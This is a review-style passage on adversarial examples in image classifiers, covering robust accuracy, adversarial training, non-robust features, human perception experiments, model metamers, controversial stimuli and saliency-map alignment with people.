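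A linear classifier shows how such small changes can matter. It multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who wants the answer "cat" raises each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.1 × 8/255, or about 0.003, to the score. But all of them push the same way, so together they add

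3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6.

If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, this is enough to change its output from a 99% probability of "dog" to a 99% probability of "cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.17. This is why a network can remain accurate under random noise and still fail on a perturbation that looks fainter.

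Neural networks behave almost linearly only when the changes to their input are small enough, so an attacker can apply the same method in several small steps. At each step, a program works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, and shifts the value slightly in that direction. If a value goes beyond the limit, the program moves it back to the limit.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

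*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbations tried, up to a fixed size. Nobody can try every perturbation, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack and also records any lower accuracies from other evaluations. One network on its CIFAR-10 list had a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack but 7.4% in another evaluation that included 30 restarts of a single attack.

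The main defence is *adversarial training*. Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal numbers, θ, to make the average error L on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the worst error that an attacker can cause:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images, then adjusts the network to classify the perturbed versions correctly. With a typical ten-step attack, this makes each round of training about nine times as expensive, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

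### Useful features that people ignore

The arithmetic of the linear classifier explains how tiny changes add up, but not why a trained network would have weights that respond to patterns people don't notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that these patterns really do help predict the label, and that training doesn't favor ears or a tail over any other pattern that predicts equally well.

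"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number, adjusted to average 0 across images. With two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robust* if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the most damaging change to each image within a set limit. A useful feature that fails this test is a *non-robust feature*.

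For example, suppose a feature averages 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats. If an attacker can shift it by only 0.2, it still averages 0.3 for dogs and is robust. With a shift of 2, the average for dogs can fall to −1.5, and a classifier that relies on the feature will classify them as cats.

To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

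1. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose a different target category, say "cat".
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinarily trained network answer "cat".
3. They labelled the result "cat", although to people it still showed a dog.
4. They repeated this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested that network on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

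In one version they chose the target categories at random, so what people could see in a picture was almost useless for predicting its label. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs might be labelled "cat" and all cats "ship". A network that learned from this second set to recognise dogs by their visible shape would then mislabel normal dogs as "cat".

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal pictures from a reduced ImageNet |
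|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. Choosing the targets by a fixed rule is a more convincing test than choosing them at random, because perturbations can carry a little visible information about the target category. Gabriel Goh found that this information could produce a small amount of accuracy when the targets were random. But under the fixed rule, the visible features pointed to the wrong answer, so the network must have got its 43.7% mainly from the perturbations.

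The same idea may explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar pictures probably learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations made for a ResNet-50.

They also did the reverse by building a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with fairly good robust accuracy, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

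### Errors or real patterns?

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked what kind of thing these features are. The relabelling experiment counts against what many researchers had assumed, that perturbations change a network's answer because the network has memorised random quirks of its training pictures. A random quirk would not help the network classify new pictures.

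Buckner compares the problem to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from past observations which word will fit emeralds examined after that date. People find "green" natural and "grue" absurd, even though the evidence supports both equally. A network has a similar choice between classifying a picture by floppy ears and classifying it by a faint pattern spread across the whole image.

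Non-robust features might be real properties of dogs that people miss, either because human eyesight is too coarse or because people can't take in patterns spread so widely. They might also be artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph, which can help to predict where the sun was but isn't part of the scene. Because artefacts can also aid prediction, accuracy alone doesn't show which kind a feature is. Buckner concludes that the field needs a theory of artefacts for neural networks.

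The relabelling experiment cannot settle this either. Its test pictures came from the same collections as its training pictures, so a shortcut would look the same as a useful feature.

Later work on the 2019 account showed that some perturbations do exploit plain errors. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network, but another network trained on them can't learn to classify normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular network.

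*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides non-robust features into artefacts of the dataset and small patterns that look meaningless on their own but occur with the larger patterns people use. These small patterns would be real properties of the object, even though a perturbation that targets them looks like noise.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) supports the artefact reading. It reports that non-robust features from networks trained with labels were much less useful than ordinary features under other training methods, including some that use no labels. A real property of dogs should help most methods of learning about dogs, so this result suggests that many non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

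### People with a fraction of a second to look

If people were completely unaffected by these perturbations, that would be strong evidence that they use different features from the networks. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, since a change that works on many networks is more likely to work on another visual system. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, roughly as the eye does. They limited the perturbations to 32/255, which is large enough to see on a screen, but people could generally still recognise the object when they had time.

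Participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then chose between two names, such as "cat" and "dog". A perturbation might cause errors just by making the picture harder to see, so the team also showed pictures with the perturbation upside down. This control had the same amount of contrast and detail, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures. Most participants were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

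In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, possibly the same data. The perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the control (95% confidence interval). Part of this increase may have occurred because the perturbation covered more of the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog than the control did. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls.

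Another of Elsayed and colleagues' conditions avoids this problem. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane shouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat, yet in all three groups of pictures, people chose the perturbation's target significantly more than half the time.

### Guessing the machine's label

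Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images, told them that a machine had named each one, and asked them to work out which name it had chosen. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that the network AlexNet classifies as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and a random label from the set. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

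Colour alone might be enough for people to pick the network's label over a random one, since an orange-yellow blob suggests a bagel more than a pinwheel. In the next experiment, people therefore chose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". They still preferred the first choice for 71% of the images, down from 94% when the alternative was random. When asked directly what the image was, with all 48 labels to choose from, people also agreed with the network more often than chance for 81% of the images.

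These percentages count every image on which people agreed with the network more often than chance, even by a small margin. Most of the images were not small perturbations of photographs. The images most like the usual small perturbations were 100 handwritten digits that a network misread after up to 14% of the pixels were changed. People guessed the network's wrong answer more often than chance for 73 of these digits, but only because the experiment did not let them choose the digit they saw.

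In a reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović and colleagues argued that the agreement was weak, varied widely between people and images, and came mostly from educated guesses. Participants could match a superficial feature such as colour to one of the few labels on offer. Agreement dropped to near chance when the team controlled the choice of images and labels, the attack that produced the images, and the network's training data. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom chose it, especially if the other labels shared its superficial features.

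The reply weakens the claim that people see what the network sees. By comparing labels, people can often guess why a machine labeled an image "bagel", even if the image doesn't look like a bagel to them.

### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, between 2/255 and 16/255, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments:

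| The two versions | Choices that matched the network's (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| A cat perturbed to be more cat-like for networks, and the same cat perturbed to be less so | 53–55% |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 55–57% |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards a different category | 55–57% |

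Cat was one of several categories that the team tested. The third experiment is the strongest because people saw the same pair of pictures in both halves and only the question changed. For example, they might have to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and later which looked more like a truck. If they had just been choosing the sharper or less distorted picture, their answers would not have depended on the question.

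With the smallest perturbations, 52% of people's choices in the third experiment matched the target, compared with 85.3% of the choices made by a network that was not used to create the perturbations. If the perturbation decided some choices and a coin toss decided the rest, the perturbation would have decided about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. Lapses of attention pull people's figure towards 50%, so the real difference may be slightly smaller.

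An effect of this size means that people's choices shifted slightly on average, not that anyone saw a cat. With nearly 400 people answering many questions, a two-point difference can be detected even if no single person would notice it. The effect was spread fairly evenly across the pictures rather than coming from a few unusual ones. When people had to name one perturbed picture, they made few errors even at 16/255. The network's answer changes completely under the same conditions, so the difference between people and networks remains large. But people do seem somewhat sensitive to the features involved, so it is unlikely that all of these features are artefacts of neural networks.

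The type of network used to make the perturbation also matters. The team compared perturbations from a convolutional network and a vision transformer of almost equal accuracy. When people had to choose between the two, they tended to pick the transformer's version as more like the target. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, and the transformer also had a slightly higher shape bias (46.9% compared with 41.7%). Perturbations that slightly alter contours may therefore influence people most, though edges correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16).

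### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

An ordinarily trained network on RobustBench classifies 94.8% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and none of the perturbed ones. An early adversarially trained network, from 2018, reached a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The leader in April 2026 was a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues. CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, is much harder, and RobustBench lists a best result there of under 43%. For ImageNet, the figures in this table come from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*:

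| Test | Largest change to any value | Top model's ordinary accuracy | Top model's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet limit is half as large, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the others. It may also be slightly too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone. A stronger attack lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with the same defence from 75.3% to 73.1%.

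Progress on these leaderboards has slowed, and in July 2026 the newest model on any of the lists that Bunzel examined still dated from 2024. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarially trained networks were also on average about eight percentage points less accurate on unperturbed pictures than ordinary networks of the same design. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts this loss of accuracy, because adversarial training stops a network from using features that are useful but fragile.

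More training data and larger models improve robustness only slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. The attacks included masks, random noise and changes of style, which are easier to withstand than perturbations optimised against the model.

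Even high robust accuracy would not guarantee humanlike categories. Reznik and colleagues found that four robust networks did no better than chance at predicting people's answers to images designed to make each network disagree with another.

### Perturbed images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated how far adversarial training could go on CIFAR-10 if cost were no object. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable numbers on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures, then fitted a formula to the error:

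error = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the size of the network, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E stays. The constants depend on how realistic the generated pictures are. Even with perfectly realistic pictures, the formula implied that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take around 10^30 calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the paper's best network, so the prediction extrapolates very far beyond the results.

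To see what might cause the limit, the team looked at the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under attack. Three team members classified about 64% of them correctly on average, and the chat model GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If the three people got all of the other 7,371 pictures right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, almost the same as the predicted limit for networks.

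The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because too few of the four observers could reliably recognise the original object. In 39% of these, most observers gave the same wrong answer as the network, whether or not they were confident. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. The perturbation had changed what people saw, which goes well beyond biasing their choices.

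The attacked network's robustness may explain why. An ordinary network relies partly on features that people ignore, so an attacker can change its answer without changing much that people see. Adversarial training removes many of those features, so the attacker has to alter features that people use too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work on larger photographs, which also found that perturbations made for robust networks fool people more easily.

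The match between the two figures of about 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. It depends on three people from the research team and on the assumption that they would make no mistakes on the 7,371 pictures they didn't see. They also got more than a tenth of the 2,629 pictures wrong without any perturbation, so some of the pictures were already hard. The perturbations were designed to fool the network, and ones optimised against a human brain might fool people more often, so 90.5% is not a human robust accuracy in the sense used for networks.

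Removing the invalid pictures makes the test fairer but leaves a gap of about 17 percentage points. The network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%.

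## Images on which machines are confident and people disagree

Adversarial perturbations change an existing photograph only slightly, but nearly all possible images differ from it much more. To find images among these that a model classifies as a cat, for example, researchers start from random noise or an image generator and use the model's responses to guide the search. They then check whether people agree with the model's classifications.

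This method looks for the opposite of an adversarial mistake. The picture changes while the model's answer stays "cat", and the result may no longer look like a cat to people. A model that no small perturbation could fool might still classify television static as a cat.

### Model metamers

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because the eye reduces the spectrum to signals from three types of sensor. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) give this in *MAME* as a classic example of *metamers*, stimuli that differ physically but are equivalent to an observer. A *model metamer* is a synthesised image that produces nearly the same internal activity in a model as a given natural image.

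Networks have metamers because they discard information. ResNet-50 takes in a picture as 150,528 numbers and reduces it to 2,048 near the end of the network. Some of this loss is useful, since recognising a cat means ignoring the lighting and the cat's position. Metamers can show whether a network discards the same information as people do.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

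1. They chose a photograph and one stage of a network, and recorded the activity A that the photograph produced there.
2. They started a new image as random noise and recorded its activity A′ at the same stage.
3. They adjusted the new image's pixels slightly to reduce the difference ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, leaving the network unchanged, and repeated this 24,000 times.
4. They kept the result only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than that of randomly paired pictures, and if the network gave both the same label.

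In these networks, a match at one stage carries over to all later stages, including the final answer. Earlier stages can still differ, so a metamer made from a late stage may look nothing like the photograph.

The team used 400 photographs from 16 everyday categories. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then saw a mask, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph.

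All ten standard networks, including five trained on larger datasets than ImageNet, gave the same result. Metamers from the early stages closely resembled the photographs, and people recognised them easily. Recognition fell at later stages and was near chance at the last ones, where many of the metamers looked like noise. People's answers to these images had no reliable pattern, so the metamers did not look like some other object either.

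Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks given a high shape bias by training on repainted pictures. Training a network to follow shape when shape and texture conflict therefore does not make it ignore the same things that people ignore.

Adversarial training made the networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, though the late-stage ones were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect.

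But the networks that best resisted adversarial attacks did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual models, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognition was 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained models differed from the rest on both measures. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust, modified versions of AlexNet. The one that smoothed its signals before each reduction in resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the one that began with filters modelled on the brain's first visual area.

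Robustness and recognisable metamers are separate requirements, and a model can meet either one without the other. A robust model must label as "cat" every image that people cannot tell apart from a given photograph of a cat. For its metamers to be recognisable, every image that the model cannot tell apart from that photograph must look like a cat to people.

### What several models have in common

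Most networks failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of other standard networks. The metamers that other networks recognised tended to be those that people also recognised. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these differences between networks.

People may have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can make metamers for an individual person, because that would require detailed access to the person's brain activity. Feather and colleagues answer that several changes to the networks greatly reduced the networks' peculiarities, so a system can recognise objects without having such large ones.

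If the peculiarities of individual networks cause the failures, people should find an image easier to recognise when it matches several networks at once. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching to a different network after every ten adjustments to the image. Metamers made from the late stages of four convolutional networks remained recognisable, as did those from a group of adversarially trained convolutional networks. Groups of ordinary vision transformers did not produce recognisable metamers. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them.

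Other networks scored the images in this experiment. This is reasonable because their recognition had closely tracked people's, but the experiment did not test people. An image that must match several networks can also differ less from the photograph. Some of the ensemble metamers looked like close reconstructions of the original, so they may have been recognisable just because they had changed less.

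In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that differed as much as possible from an original while keeping the activity of one output, such as the one for "cup", nearly constant. They measured the difference at an earlier stage of the network. To keep the results fairly natural, they searched only images that a generator could produce.

When 25 people sorted these images into 12 categories, they did better with those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from a standard one. The advantage was largest when the program had changed the pixels directly and shrank when it had changed the activity of deeper stages. A simpler test, using the images that most strongly activated the adversarially trained network's outputs, would have made that network look almost humanlike, because people classified those images about as accurately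 as natural photographs.

These experiments all start with what a model ignores, so they reveal little about what people ignore. Kamao and colleagues measure that directly by altering a photograph along directions taken from a network's features, asking people whether they can see the difference, and using the answers to choose the next image. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than in its late ones, which the team takes as a sign that the network matches people less well in early processing. This does not contradict the metamer results, because participants judged whether images looked the same rather than naming objects. The comparison between early and late features also depends on what counts as an equally large change in each.

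### How many images a network calls a cat

Each metamer matches one photograph. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a category, which they call its *perceptual manifold*. For a category c, it is

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where x is any image with values between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the network's probability for c. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values.

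To sample from the set, a program fills an image with random noise. It then repeatedly adjusts the pixel values slightly to raise the model's probability for "cat", resetting any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, until the probability passes 90%. Different starting noise gives different samples.

The team then estimated how many independent directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these directions, the *participation ratio* is

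dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Ten equal variances give a dimension of 10. If one variance is 9 and the other nine are each 1, the dimension is 18² / 90, or 3.6, because one direction accounts for half of the variation.

| | Values per image | Dimension of the model's set | Dimension of photographs of one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
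| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP has no fixed categories, so the team used its score for how well an image matches a text. Photographs typically score about 0.3 for a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The team required at least 0.6. The program reached this score with images that looked like noise, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The dimension was about the same for the gibberish as for real descriptions. A high CLIP score therefore doesn't guarantee that the image shows what the text describes, or that the text means anything.

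Salvatore and colleagues call the difference between 3,060 and 10 dimensions "exponential misalignment", because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension. They conclude that networks assign exponentially many images to a category that people would not put there.

However, the figure of 10 comes from photographs, not from asking people which images they would accept. People also recognise cats in drawings, in silhouettes and through a lot of noise. Strictly speaking, the set of images that people accept also has all 3,072 dimensions, because a clear photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a slight change to any combination of its values. The participation ratio barely reflects this because it gives little weight to directions with small variances.

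Noise shows how much the choice of images matters. Suppose photographs of cats have a dimension of 10, and we add independent noise to every value. Let r be the variance of the noise divided by the average variance of the photographs' values. Ignoring the limits on brightness, the dimension becomes

(1 + r)² / (0.1 + (2r + r²) / 3,072).

Noise as strong as the photographs' own variation (r = 1) raises the dimension from 10 to about 40. Noise with twice that standard deviation (r = 4) raises it to about 230, close to the 250 of the most robust networks. It is not known whether people could still recognise such small pictures under that much noise. Drawings would also add variation. The gap between people and the most robust networks could therefore be much smaller than the difference between 10 and 250.

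Noisy photographs could hardly explain a dimension of 3,060, though. The sampled images are also better evidence than the dimensions. A standard network assigns a probability above 90% to "cat" for images in which no cat is visible, and a program can find such an image starting from almost any noise.

### Dimension and robustness

If a category's set extends in nearly every direction, every image should be close to it, and a small change should move a picture of a dog into the "cat" set. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified set shaped like an ellipsoid. The average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so each direction in which the set has no extent adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance between a random image and the set. For images with 3,072 values, that distance is around 500 if the set has few dimensions, and around 50 if it extends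 in all directions and is about as large as they estimate the standard network's set to be.

The results from 18 CIFAR-10 networks fit this account. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, and the program had to move further from the starting noise to reach them. In a few cases the samples also became recognisable. A network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and its sets for these categories had 140, 133 and 80 dimensions. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% produced only unrecognisable samples, from sets with about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions.

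These results do not show that a high dimension causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training pushes the "cat" set away from pictures of other things, which could lower its dimension as a side effect. The sampling method also links the two measurements. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so samples that reach the set after a tiny change keep almost all of the noise's dimensions. Samples that need large changes depend more on the network and less on the noise. A measured dimension near 3,072 may therefore mainly mean that the set lies close to almost any noise image.

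The samples are also limited as evidence about categories because a standard classifier cannot answer "none of these". The network's errors on static are a real difference from people, but they do not show that it puts the boundary between cats and dogs in a different place.

### Images that divide two models

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) compared models by generating controversial stimuli, which are images optimised so that two models confidently give different answers. People cannot agree with both models, so their answers always count against at least one of them. The method also avoids an assumption made in tests with adversarial perturbations, that the altered image still shows the original object.

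For models A and B and the digits 7 and 3, the score of an image is the smallest of four numbers:

- the probability that A assigns to 7
- 1 minus the probability that A assigns to 3
- the probability that B assigns to 3
- 1 minus the probability that B assigns to 7

Suppose model A assigns 0.95 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while model B assigns 0.80 to 3 and 0.10 to 7. The four numbers are 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, and the score is the lowest of them, 0.80. Each digit has its own probability, so a model can detect several digits in an image or none. A program started with noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the score, and the team accepted images that reached 0.75.

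In one experiment, 30 people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits for how likely each digit was to be present. When the program designed images to make two standard classifiers disagree, the images usually meant nothing to people. This happened even with a classifier that had also been trained on pictures without digits, so a lack of such examples does not fully explain why networks detect objects in noise.

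A generative model best predicted people's ratings. It had a separate network for each digit and classified each image by finding the network that could best account for it. In a second experiment, with 60 people and CIFAR-10 categories, the best predictor was a hybrid model trained both to label pictures and to estimate how probable a picture was. Two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the standard classifiers.

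This is some evidence that human recognition has a generative component. Unlike the results from Imagen, whose humanlike errors may have come from its low-resolution input, this evidence does not depend on that model. But the generative model was worse than standard classifiers at predicting people's ratings of ordinary digits, and a simpler generative model came last on CIFAR-10. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the hybrid was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks. No model in either experiment predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

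### Testing the boundaries of robust networks

When Golan and colleagues set two robust models against each other, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images. Reznik and colleagues wanted images that people could sort, so they searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks and two transformers, and eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and garbage truck. They made each image in four steps:

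1. They assigned a different category to each of two classifiers, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other.
2. A program proposed 22 settings for the generator, each a list of 130 numbers. Two of these controlled the mixture of the two categories and the other 128 controlled everything else.
3. It scored the resulting images by how much probability each classifier gave to its assigned category, and used the scores to choose the next settings. It continued for up to 500 rounds.
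4. The team ran the search at least eight times for each combination of classifiers and categories and kept the three most controversial images.

This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, so ten people judged each image. They chose between the two assigned categories and had no time limit.

| Predictor | Agreement with individual people's choices |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images designed to divide them from another classifier | 48.6–51.3% |
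| The same four, on images designed to divide two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all images | 67.3% on average (60.7–73.2%) |
| Another person | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |

The four classifiers scored near 50%, or chance, on the images that targeted them, even for images that all ten people agreed on and for choices that people said they were certain about. Ambiguous images therefore don't explain these scores.

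Much of the result follows from how the team selected the images. The two targeted classifiers always gave opposite answers, and people had to choose one of the two, so every human choice agreed with exactly one classifier. The scores of each pair therefore add up to 100%, and the four classifiers had to average 50% whatever people answered. Even if two classifiers each agreed with people on 99% of all images, each would agree with people on only about half of the images the classifiers disagreed on.

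An individual classifier could still have scored well. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's category preferences, with some added randomness. That classifier agreed with the simulated people about 86% of the time on the images that targeted it. The other three would have had to average about 38%. The actual scores rule out one of the four being much closer to people than the rest, but they do not measure how far all four are from people in general.

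The 17 other classifiers provide a fairer figure because the team did not use them, or any close relatives of them, to create or select images. On average, these 17 agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time, while another person agreed 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Chance agreement is 50%, so the classifiers were 17.3 points above chance, a little over half of the 31.3 points for people.

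Comparing the classifiers with a single person is lenient to them, because a classifier that always chose the majority's answer could have scored about 88%. But the images came from a search for the weaknesses of robust networks, and nobody searched for images that divide two people, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. The 17 classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they did not share one alternative set of categories. Their choices differed from people's in different ways, as the standard networks' had with their metamers.

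The experiment cannot show whether adversarial training made these classifiers more or less humanlike, because it included no standard classifiers for comparison. The evidence that adversarial training helps comes from the CIFAR-10 ratings, the metamers and experiments that use networks to change what people see.

### Steering what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used neural networks to alter pictures towards a chosen category and asked people what they saw. Changes guided by an adversarially trained network moved people's answers towards that category, but changes guided by a standard network did not. These changes were much larger than the usual adversarial perturbations. The team reports very specific control over people's answers at a limit that, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, would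 change each pixel value by about 8% of the full range.

Reznik and colleagues cite *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) as evidence that images made with adversarially trained networks also have corresponding effects in the visual cortex of monkeys. They also cite 2026 work by Prince and colleagues, which found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons than non-robust networks did.

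Reznik and colleagues reconcile these findings with their own by distinguishing partial correspondence between networks and people from shared category boundaries. A network can steer people towards "dog" by identifying some changes that make a picture more dog-like to people as well, even if it doesn't divide dogs from lions where people do. Similarly, two people can agree that adding yellow makes red paint more orange but disagree about when the paint becomes orange.

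Adversarial training also has little effect on where a network puts such boundaries, because it covers only images very close to the training pictures. The generator's half-lion, half-car images lie further away, so a network can classify them in almost any way without penalty. This may be why Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between robust accuracy and agreement with people across the 17 classifiers, although with so few classifiers they could have missed a moderate one.

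## Diagnostic image regions and brain responses

Observers can agree on the boundary between lions and race cars while relying on different visual features. Researchers have therefore compared which parts of a picture matter to people and to models, and measured how well a model's internal activity predicts the activity of neurons in a monkey's brain. By both measures, networks at first became more like primates as their accuracy rose, but several studies report that this trend has since reversed.

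### Clicks and gradients

The largest set of human maps comes from ClickMe, an online game. A player marks the parts of a picture that seem important for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network tries to name the object from them. Another person did the naming in an older version, Clicktionary. The more often players clicked on a pixel, the higher its value in the picture's map. ClickMe produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures and Clicktionary for 200. Players mostly marked faces on animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

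A model's map comes from its *gradient*. If s is the score that the model gives to a category, the value at pixel i is ∂s/∂xᵢ, the rate at which s changes when the pixel's value xᵢ changes slightly. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) ranked the pixels of each picture by importance in the human and model maps and correlated the ranks. Maps from two random halves of the players correlated at 0.66, so they divided each model's correlation by 0.66 and called the result its alignment.

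The best of 84 models, DenseNet-121, had an alignment of 38%, which is a raw correlation of about 0.25. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, had an alignment of 22%, the same as a network with an accuracy of 63%. Players tend to click near the centre, so as a control, the team averaged all the human maps into one and used it for every picture. Only 42 of the 84 models did better than this fixed map.

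In their 2025 survey, Linsley and colleagues found that alignment peaked with a different model, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and dropped steeply among more accurate models. They report that this model explains about 50% of the variance in the human maps, but their measure is also a correlation, and a correlation of 0.5 would correspond to only 25% of the variance.

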